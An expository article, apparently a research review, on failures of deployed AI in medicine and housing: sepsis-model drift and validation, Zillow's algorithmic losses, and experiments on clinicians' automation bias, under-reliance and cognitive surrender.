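To measure the failure, researchers needed a list of every patient who had developed sepsis, including those without alerts, and the times of each score and treatment. Sánchez calls the failure, which routine use had missed, "calibration decay". The Michigan study can't show decay, because it measured the model over a single period that began in the year of its release. Showing decay requires measuring the same model at least twice in the same hospital, with the same definition of sepsis.

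Later evidence suggests that the model was weak from the start and transferred poorly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients, and found an area under the curve of 0.65. In one of those studies, the values at nine hospitals in a single network ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. These differences between hospitals are larger than many of the changes over time that people worry about.

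### How the second version has done

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients, and it did better at every site. The old version did no worse than in the earlier studies, but the definition of sepsis had changed, so this is only weak evidence that its performance had not declined over time.

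With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The share varied partly because sepsis was more common at some hospitals than at others. The MetroHealth system in Cleveland had the highest area under the curve, 0.92, and 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower area under the curve, 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

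These figures count each hospital stay once. If each prediction is counted separately, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. The study also left out patients who already had sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

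Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested directly whether performance declined over time. The Mass General Brigham hospitals trained the second version on their patients from early 2023 and ran it from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The researchers calculated its performance for each week and detected no decline. This is encouraging, but the test lasted less than six months and did not include a pandemic.

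### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

The first version was in use during a much more disruptive period, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

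Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This change in the mix of patients could explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts, but it would not by itself explain why the total number of alerts rose while the number of patients fell. Many people had arrived with a new infection whose signs resemble those of bacterial sepsis. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Even if they were, a hospital's response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection and may not suit a viral one.

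The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Its staff had worked with the model's poor accuracy in 2019, but no one had published a warning. Ward staff can notice a sudden increase in alerts within days. If the model had instead issued fewer alerts and missed more patients, they would have had no such obvious sign of a problem.

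### Zillow's houses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses directly in 2018. It relied heavily on algorithms to estimate what a house would sell for after a few months and some repairs, and based its offers on those estimates. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had bought many in the previous quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had been far less predictable than the company had expected.

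House prices rose extraordinarily fast during the pandemic, but the rise slowed in the summer of 2021. The same house features and recent sales on the street now implied a different price three months later, which is a change in P(Y|X). This shift is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Opendoor, a rival that also bought houses by algorithm, kept operating in the same market.

A company that bases its offers on a model's estimates can also lose money when those estimates are right on average. Suppose several houses are each worth $300,000, and the model values half of them at $290,000 and half at $310,000. Its average error across all the houses is zero. But owners who know what their houses are worth will refuse the low offers and accept the high ones, so the company overpays by $10,000 for every house it buys.

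### How a system changes its own later data

Hospitals face a similar problem when an alert helps prevent the outcome it predicts. For example, 100 patients might have the same worrying pattern of pulse, temperature and blood results, and 40 of them would develop organ failure without early treatment. The model raises an alert for all of them, doctors give antibiotics at once, and only 10 develop organ failure. If analysts then retrain the model on these patients' records, it will estimate the risk for this pattern at 10%. If the hospital alerts staff only when the risk is above 20%, the alerts for such patients will stop, and 40 in every 100 will again develop organ failure.

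Such an effect can occur only if alerts change what happens to patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with about a 19% lower risk of death. Other improvements that hospitals made at the same time may explain part of this association, but it makes the problem more than theoretical.

Using a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. Researchers often count a patient as having a suspected infection when a doctor orders both antibiotics and a culture to look for bacteria. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order them for a patient who would otherwise have had neither. If that patient also has failing organs, the record shows sepsis and the alert counts as correct. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they note that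 the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and that all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

The cleanest remedy is to run a model silently, without showing its alerts to staff, as Mass General Brigham did. The four health systems in the other study could not do this with both versions because they depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to defend once staff believe the alerts save lives.

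### Can monitoring and retraining solve this?

An engineer might argue that this is ordinary maintenance, and that a system's owner should monitor its performance and retrain it when performance drops. The second sepsis model supports this view, since a new design and local training together greatly improved performance. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts using retinal photographs from 44,135 patients, and concluded that effective tools for detecting them exist and are easy to adopt. It recommends testing the tools next on real shifts in deployed systems.

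Software can also help trace the cause. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The researchers measured how much each input had changed between the first and last years studied, and how strongly it affected the score. They then retrained the model without the suspect inputs to see how much of the drift remained.

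A computer can continuously monitor P(X) using the inputs alone, and the number of alerts is also easy to count, but neither shows whether the predictions are still right. A large change in the inputs may be harmless, and P(Y|X) can change while the inputs look the same. To check the predictions, someone needs the true outcomes for a sample of recent cases, from a source that the system has not influenced.

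Some outcomes become known without an expert's judgment. Every house that Zillow bought eventually had a sale price, so the losses became obvious within months. Deaths and hospital readmissions are also recorded this way, although treatment may have affected whether they occurred. For outcomes like these, the engineer's reply is largely right.

Most diagnoses need an expert. The standard for sepsis is a physician reading the patient's full record, and automatic definitions only approximate it. Dutta and colleagues compared three of these definitions and found that the same model, on the same patients, had an area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to decide which definition a hospital should use. The team also reviewed 35 patient records by hand to confirm that its software applied the definitions correctly.

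Screening that runs without a specialist takes the most effort to monitor, because its normal operation produces no second opinion on the patients it clears. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that autonomous retinal systems gain speed and reach by giving up continual feedback from clinicians. Suppose that 5% of a practice's patients have retinopathy and the system's sensitivity falls from 87% to 77%. Of every thousand patients, the system clears roughly 870, and the number of those with missed disease rises from about 6 to about 12. A specialist who rechecked 100 of the cleared patients would expect to find about one missed case either way. Detecting the change reliably would take well over a thousand rechecks by a specialist who is good at reading retinas without the machine. If specialists lose that skill, the labels used for monitoring and retraining get worse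 too. Ahmad told Rosenbluth he worried about this, asking how he would spot the errors if he lost his skills.

Wong and colleagues write in the 2026 study that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. They cite *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data. A hospital could report this after a single check, so the share that monitors its models continuously is probably lower.

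Published checks are even scarcer. Patel and colleagues searched for outside evaluations of Epic's predictive tools from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 that met their criteria. Two of the seven tools had only one evaluation each. Hospitals may have run others without publishing them. A model can also stay in use after a bad result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model.

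## Over-reliance: accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong

Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output despite being able to see that it is wrong. It is difficult to spot from outside because someone who trusts a good system too much will usually give the same answers as someone who trusts it sensibly.

### When deferring is sensible

Suppose a doctor and a machine answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The machine is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

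| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 8,075 | 1,425 | 9,500 |
| Machine wrong | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The doctor and the machine disagree on 1,850 of the 10,000 questions, and the machine is right on 1,425 of those, or about 77%. A doctor with no other information about a disagreement should therefore accept the machine's answer. Always doing so reduces the doctor's errors from 1,500 to 500. The doctor would have avoided 425 of those 500 errors by working alone, but accepting the machine's answer in those cases isn't over-reliance if nothing distinguished them from the other disagreements.

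Doctors usually do know something more. Suppose this doctor feels certain about half of the questions and is right on 98% of those but only 72% of the others, while the machine is right on 95% of both halves. When the doctor is certain, they disagree on 340 questions and the doctor is right on 245 of them (72%). When the doctor is unsure, they disagree on 1,510 questions and the machine is right on 1,330 of them (88%). The doctor does best by keeping the answers that feel certain and deferring on the rest, which leads to 350 errors, fewer than the machine makes alone. A doctor who gives up a certain answer because the machine disagrees is therefore over-relying on it, but deferring when unsure is not over-reliance, even when the machine turns out to be wrong.

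This only works if feeling certain is correlated with being right. Real errors are also rarely independent, because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for both the doctor and the machine. If both were wrong on 300 questions instead of 75, they would disagree on only 1,400, and the machine would be right on 86% of those. The doctor would be right less often when overruling it, and would have no disagreement to alert them to the 300 shared errors.

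### Bias and complacency

*Automation bias* and *automation complacency* are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite other evidence against it, or to miss a problem the system did not flag even though other evidence of it was available. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. A nurse who starts checking an infusion pump every two hours instead of every half hour has become complacent, even if the pump never fails. A radiologist who studies an entire mammogram and sees a suspicious mass, but rates it harmless because the software did, shows automation bias without any lapse in attention.

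The radiologist has made an *error of commission*, which means acting on wrong advice. An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the system gave no warning, such as overlooking a tumour that the software left unmarked. Complacency can cause this error if the radiologist never looks at that part of the image, and automation bias can cause it if the radiologist looks but takes the missing mark as a sign that the tissue is healthy.

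### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, on which 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks cancerous, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. Sánchez explains in a review of the experiment that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, although the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

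Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. An inexperienced reader typically got two or three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion right, and a very experienced reader got five or six.

The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap may reflect the help readers got from correct suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been difficult even without a suggestion. The readers also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. Still, a fall of 37 percentage points among the most experienced readers is hard to explain by these causes alone. TechTarget quotes Dratsch as saying that automation bias may become a concern in breast screening because the work is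 so repetitive and standardised.

Experience gave much better protection in a more recent experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. Every resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random.

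Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. For cancers, they were right in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was correct and 12 of 25 when it was wrongly low. Wrong estimates made almost no difference to residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They were right in 90.7% of cases with a correct estimate and 89.3% of cases with a wrong one. They also reported much less confidence in the wrong estimates than the junior residents did.

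Differences in the materials probably explain why fourth-year trainees appeared to resist bad advice better than radiologists with long experience. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used written reports without images, so the findings were already in words, and the wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. A trained reader can see that a description of a typical cancer doesn't fit a low risk estimate. With a real mammogram, the reader must first decide what the image shows, and a suggested rating can influence that decision. The junior residents' results also partly reflect a lack of skill, since even with correct estimates they gave only 44% of the cancers a rating in the right range.

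### Cancers the software left unmarked

Studying errors of omission requires a different experiment, in which the system misses something and the researchers see whether people still find it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the cases so that Lunit missed a cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14.

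On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, which means a typical reader went from finding about ten of them to five or six. This is closer to over-reliance in the strict sense than the results of the experiments with wrong ratings, because the same readers had shown six weeks earlier that they could see most of these cancers.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% is small compared with the loss in sensitivity, so many readers may have looked at the tumour but judged it differently, which would be bias more than complacency. However, these rates are averages over the whole reading, so they don't show whether a reader looked at the tumour itself.

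According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers' visual search changed only when the software was wrong. Complacency should also make readers look less carefully at healthy images that the software correctly leaves unmarked, but only six of the 60 cases were of this kind, so the experiment could easily have missed that effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Readers would have spent some of the extra time checking the marks.

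On the 14 harmless cases that Lunit falsely marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they correctly cleared more of these women with the misleading marks than without them. Perhaps a mark made it easier to examine a harmless spot and dismiss it. The readers may also have been less inclined to call anything suspicious the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. Every reader did the round with AI second, so the experiment can't rule this out. The change was larger on the cancers that Lunit failed to mark (32 points, against 18), which suggests that the missing marks had an effect of their own.

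### Wrong diagnoses from language models

Advice from a chatbot is harder to check than a mark on an image, because it arrives as a finished diagnosis with reasons. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received the unaltered recommendations.

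Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases with no planted error. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the difference would be larger among those who read the wrong advice.

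The trial shows that these doctors could still over-rely on AI after taking a course on it. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish mistakes doctors make by following an AI from mistakes they would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, while an AI assistant listened and suggested likely diagnoses. The doctors could see these suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120 the suggestions were hidden,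 so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). It was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those (40%). Doctors would probably have made about 20 of the 29 errors without seeing the suggestion, but in a study without the hidden condition, all 29 would have been attributed to the assistant. The difference between the two rates, 17 percentage points after adjustment, could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

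Overall, the assistant helped doctors reach the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. The comparison somewhat favors the assistant because the researchers told doctors not to look anything up in either condition. The paper's listed affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases and to do slight harm on the easiest. However, the researchers defined a hard case by how badly unassisted doctors did on it, so if those doctors happened to give more wrong answers by chance, the case would look harder and the assistant more useful.

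### Wrong advice from a colleague

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, in which doctors received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of accepting advice when unsure. If so, replacing the software with a second doctor would not eliminate it.

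The experiment changed only the label, but real advice from machines differs from a colleague's in other ways. Software can give a radiologist an opinion on every image of the day, which a colleague rarely does. Sánchez also considers it plausible that the fluent, confident language of generative models makes their errors harder to reject, but found no study that tested this directly.

How hard the advice is to check probably matters more than who gives it. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can check an algorithm's mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who is short of time therefore gains little from the advice unless they accept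 it on trust.

### Error rates in experiments and in clinics

In all five experiments on wrong or missing machine advice described above, the advice was wrong at least 30% of the time.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms (30%) | Correct advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 consultations (36%) | Wrong advice that stayed hidden |
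| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases (47%) | No advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of all readings | Correct advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases (50%) | Correct advice |

Researchers plant this many errors so that they can measure how readers respond without needing a huge number of images. If a system missed one cancer in a thousand mammograms, a reader would have to examine many thousands of them to produce enough data. The experiments therefore show what tends to happen when the system is wrong, but they can't show how many patients are harmed, because that also depends on how often it is wrong.

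AI seldom misses cancers in real screening mammograms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled results from studies of such mammograms and found that AI missed a cancer in 0.02% to 0.12% of examinations, depending on the threshold for flagging one. In the NHS readers' test set, AI missed a cancer in 23% of examinations, roughly 200 times the higher of those figures.

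In the same review, however, the software wrongly flagged from 11% of examinations at the highest threshold to 72% at the lowest, so a test set with false alarms in 30% of cases is not unrealistic. In the simulated consultations, the assistant made the errors itself. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty but did not plant the errors.

Misses are also less rare when counted only among women who have cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The system flagged 54.1% of those who turned out to have cancer, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Some of the cancers the system missed may not have been visible at the time, but there were clearly many that a reader could not rely on it to mark.

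Among 100,000 women screened, a miss rate of 0.12% means the software leaves roughly 120 cancers unmarked. If the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% carried over in full, readers would find about 47 of these cancers instead of 85, a loss of 38. The net effect also depends on how many extra cancers the software helps them find elsewhere.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. That gain is net of any cancers that readers missed because the software had not marked them. If such misses were widespread, more cancers should also have come to light between screening rounds in the AI-supported group, but there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group and 1.76 in the standard group.

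MASAI doesn't rule out omissions, because it compared two ways of organising screening, not the same reader with and without AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI arm went to a single reader. The review reports that detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, and in a German study of 463,094 women, from 5.7 without AI to 6.7 with it.

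Readers also seem less easily swayed when they have already committed to an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 223 breasts without AI and again four weeks later with a commercial system, BreastView. The cases were consecutive patients from one centre, not a set chosen for the software's errors. The residents changed their rating in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Among the cases that experts considered suspicious, the share that the residents also rated suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The residents could see their earlier ratings, which would encourage them to keep those ratings. They did no second reading without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

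Accurate software can also direct attention well. Hall (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, another commercial system. They spent longer looking at the lesions when they used it, and their area under the curve was 4% higher, though their sensitivity and specificity did not change.

Readers in clinics could be more likely to accept any single error than readers in experiments, even though they see far fewer errors. When 30% of a system's answers are planted errors, people have many chances to notice that it is unreliable, and some will start to distrust it. In a screening clinic, a radiologist may see a thousand or more unmarked mammograms before one with a cancer that the software missed. Trusting the software was right for all the others, and Bainbridge's point about the limits of human vigilance fully applies. None of these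 experiments measured how likely people are to accept an error at realistic error rates.

### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, is rejecting a correct output when the evidence favoured it. In the worked case above, a doctor who never deferred to the machine would miss 1,425 questions that it got right, more than three times the 425 that a doctor would miss by always deferring.

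In 89 of the simulated consultations, doctors could see a correct main suggestion, and in 16 of these (18%) their first diagnosis differed from it. Some of these doctors may have listed the correct diagnosis second or third. When a correct suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis differed from it in 26 of 73 consultations (36%). Rejected advice may also help explain why, in one trial, GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases better than doctors who had access to it, though the researchers did not test this.

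The same reader can show both automation bias, accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, and anchoring bias, holding on to a first impression. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, some with AI output that the researchers had deliberately made discordant. In the discordant cases, automation bias occurred in 36.1% and anchoring bias in 33.9%. Explanations of the AI's output roughly halved both. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with systematically biased AI in which clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

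A hospital that simply tells its staff to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. In the simulated consultations, seeing a correct suggestion raised the share of doctors who matched it by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one raised it by about 16. Over 140 consultations, that comes to roughly 16 more correct first diagnoses and 8 more wrong ones copied from the assistant. These numbers are small and uncertain, but if doctors had halved the weight they gave to every suggestion, they would have lost about 8 correct diagnoses to avoid 4 wrong ones. To do better, they would have to be more sceptical of the wrong suggestions than of the right ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found signs that experienced clinicians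 gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, but the studies did not agree.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that common measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. A doctor may reject a suggested diagnosis but still order a useful test because of it. A count of accepted suggestions would record this as a failure.

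Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following an incorrect AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

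## Loss of critical engagement in people and organisations

*Critical engagement* means forming one's own view, looking for evidence against a system's output and being ready to reject it, before knowing whether it is wrong. Over-reliance becomes visible only when the system is wrong, but people can stop engaging critically even while every answer they accept happens to be right, and without losing any skill.

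### Two doctors who accept the same answer

Dr Hughes and Dr Lind work in the same emergency department and are equally good at reading X-rays. Each sees a patient with a sore wrist, and each time the software correctly reports no fracture. Hughes studies the image, checks the small bones where fractures are easy to miss, finds nothing and accepts the report. Lind accepts the report without opening the image. Both patients go home with the right diagnosis, and the hospital's records of the two decisions look the same.

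The two doctors would have acted differently if the report had been wrong. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of X-rays, and a doctor who looks at the image catches 70% of those errors. Of 1,000 X-rays, 20 would have a wrong report. Hughes, who looks at the images, would miss 6 of those errors, and Lind, who doesn't, would miss all 20. But on a day with 50 X-rays, there is a 36% chance that the software makes no mistakes, and then nobody could tell the doctors apart by their results.

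If a radiologist rereads every X-ray the next morning, Lind's shortcut does little harm to most patients. It matters far more if her signature is the last check, or if the hospital counts it as a second opinion. It also matters if the software gets worse. If its error rate rises from 2% to 10%, Hughes will catch 70 errors per thousand X-rays instead of 14 and will probably tell someone, while Lind will still accept every report.

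In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) class cases like Lind's, where someone accepts a correct report, as a lack of critical thinking rather than over-reliance. They add that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have weighed it carefully first.

### Offloading and surrender

*Cognitive offloading* means passing mental work to an aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a satnav. Nearly everyone does it, usually for good reason. An accountant who adds up a column with a calculator still decides which figures belong in it, and would notice a total ten times too large.

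*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026), uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The accountant would be surrendering if she asked a chatbot whether her firm could afford a new warehouse and passed on the answer without checking it. In their account, surrender is a broad tendency to let the AI do the judging, while automation bias concerns particular errors. Surrender can therefore happen even when the AI is right, as it did with Lind.

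They tested the idea with seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. A later experiment with 450 people offered about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

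| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence than the 80%, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway.

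Monetary rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected, out of those they saw, from 20% to 42%. But people still did 19 percentage points worse when the chatbot was wrong than on the one puzzle they had to solve without it. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, which also showed people that the chatbot made mistakes.

Surrender can still improve accuracy. The figures from the first experiment imply that access to a chatbot would raise people's overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming its reliability didn't change how they used it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their results on confidence are more worrying. When the chatbot was right about half the time, access to it raised accuracy by roughly 5 points but confidence by 12, and people who had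 received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The experiments recorded people's answers, but not how they reached them. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation closely and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies the last line. The first person was fooled despite engaging with the explanation, which is a different problem from surrendering judgement to the chatbot.

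One sign of critical engagement is admitting that one doesn't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people did this less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. They note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large with an AI that is usually right.

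### What office workers report

Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. They collected 936 real examples of this use, such as writing a client's specification or looking up the law for a case. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically, and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales.

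People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. The odds of critical thinking were roughly half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do it. Confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had a similar association to confidence in their own ability. People's general trust in generative AI had no detectable association with critical thinking once the researchers had accounted for these ratings.

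The written answers help explain why people skipped checking. Of the 319 responses, 83 cited trust in or reliance on the AI for the task, and 55 called the task trivial. Trouble inspecting the output came up in 58, often because people didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and had little chance to think about the results.

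These are people's own accounts, and the researchers found that some participants confused doing less work with doing less critical thinking. The sample was also young, English-speaking and already used to AI. Lee and colleagues don't claim that confidence causes people to check less. The association may partly reflect good judgement, because a person who has checked a tool fifty times and found no mistakes has reason to be confident and to check less.

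### Giving up sooner

In the preprint *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured what people do after losing AI help. They recruited American adults online and randomly gave about half of them a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem.

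| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This rule and the attention checks removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

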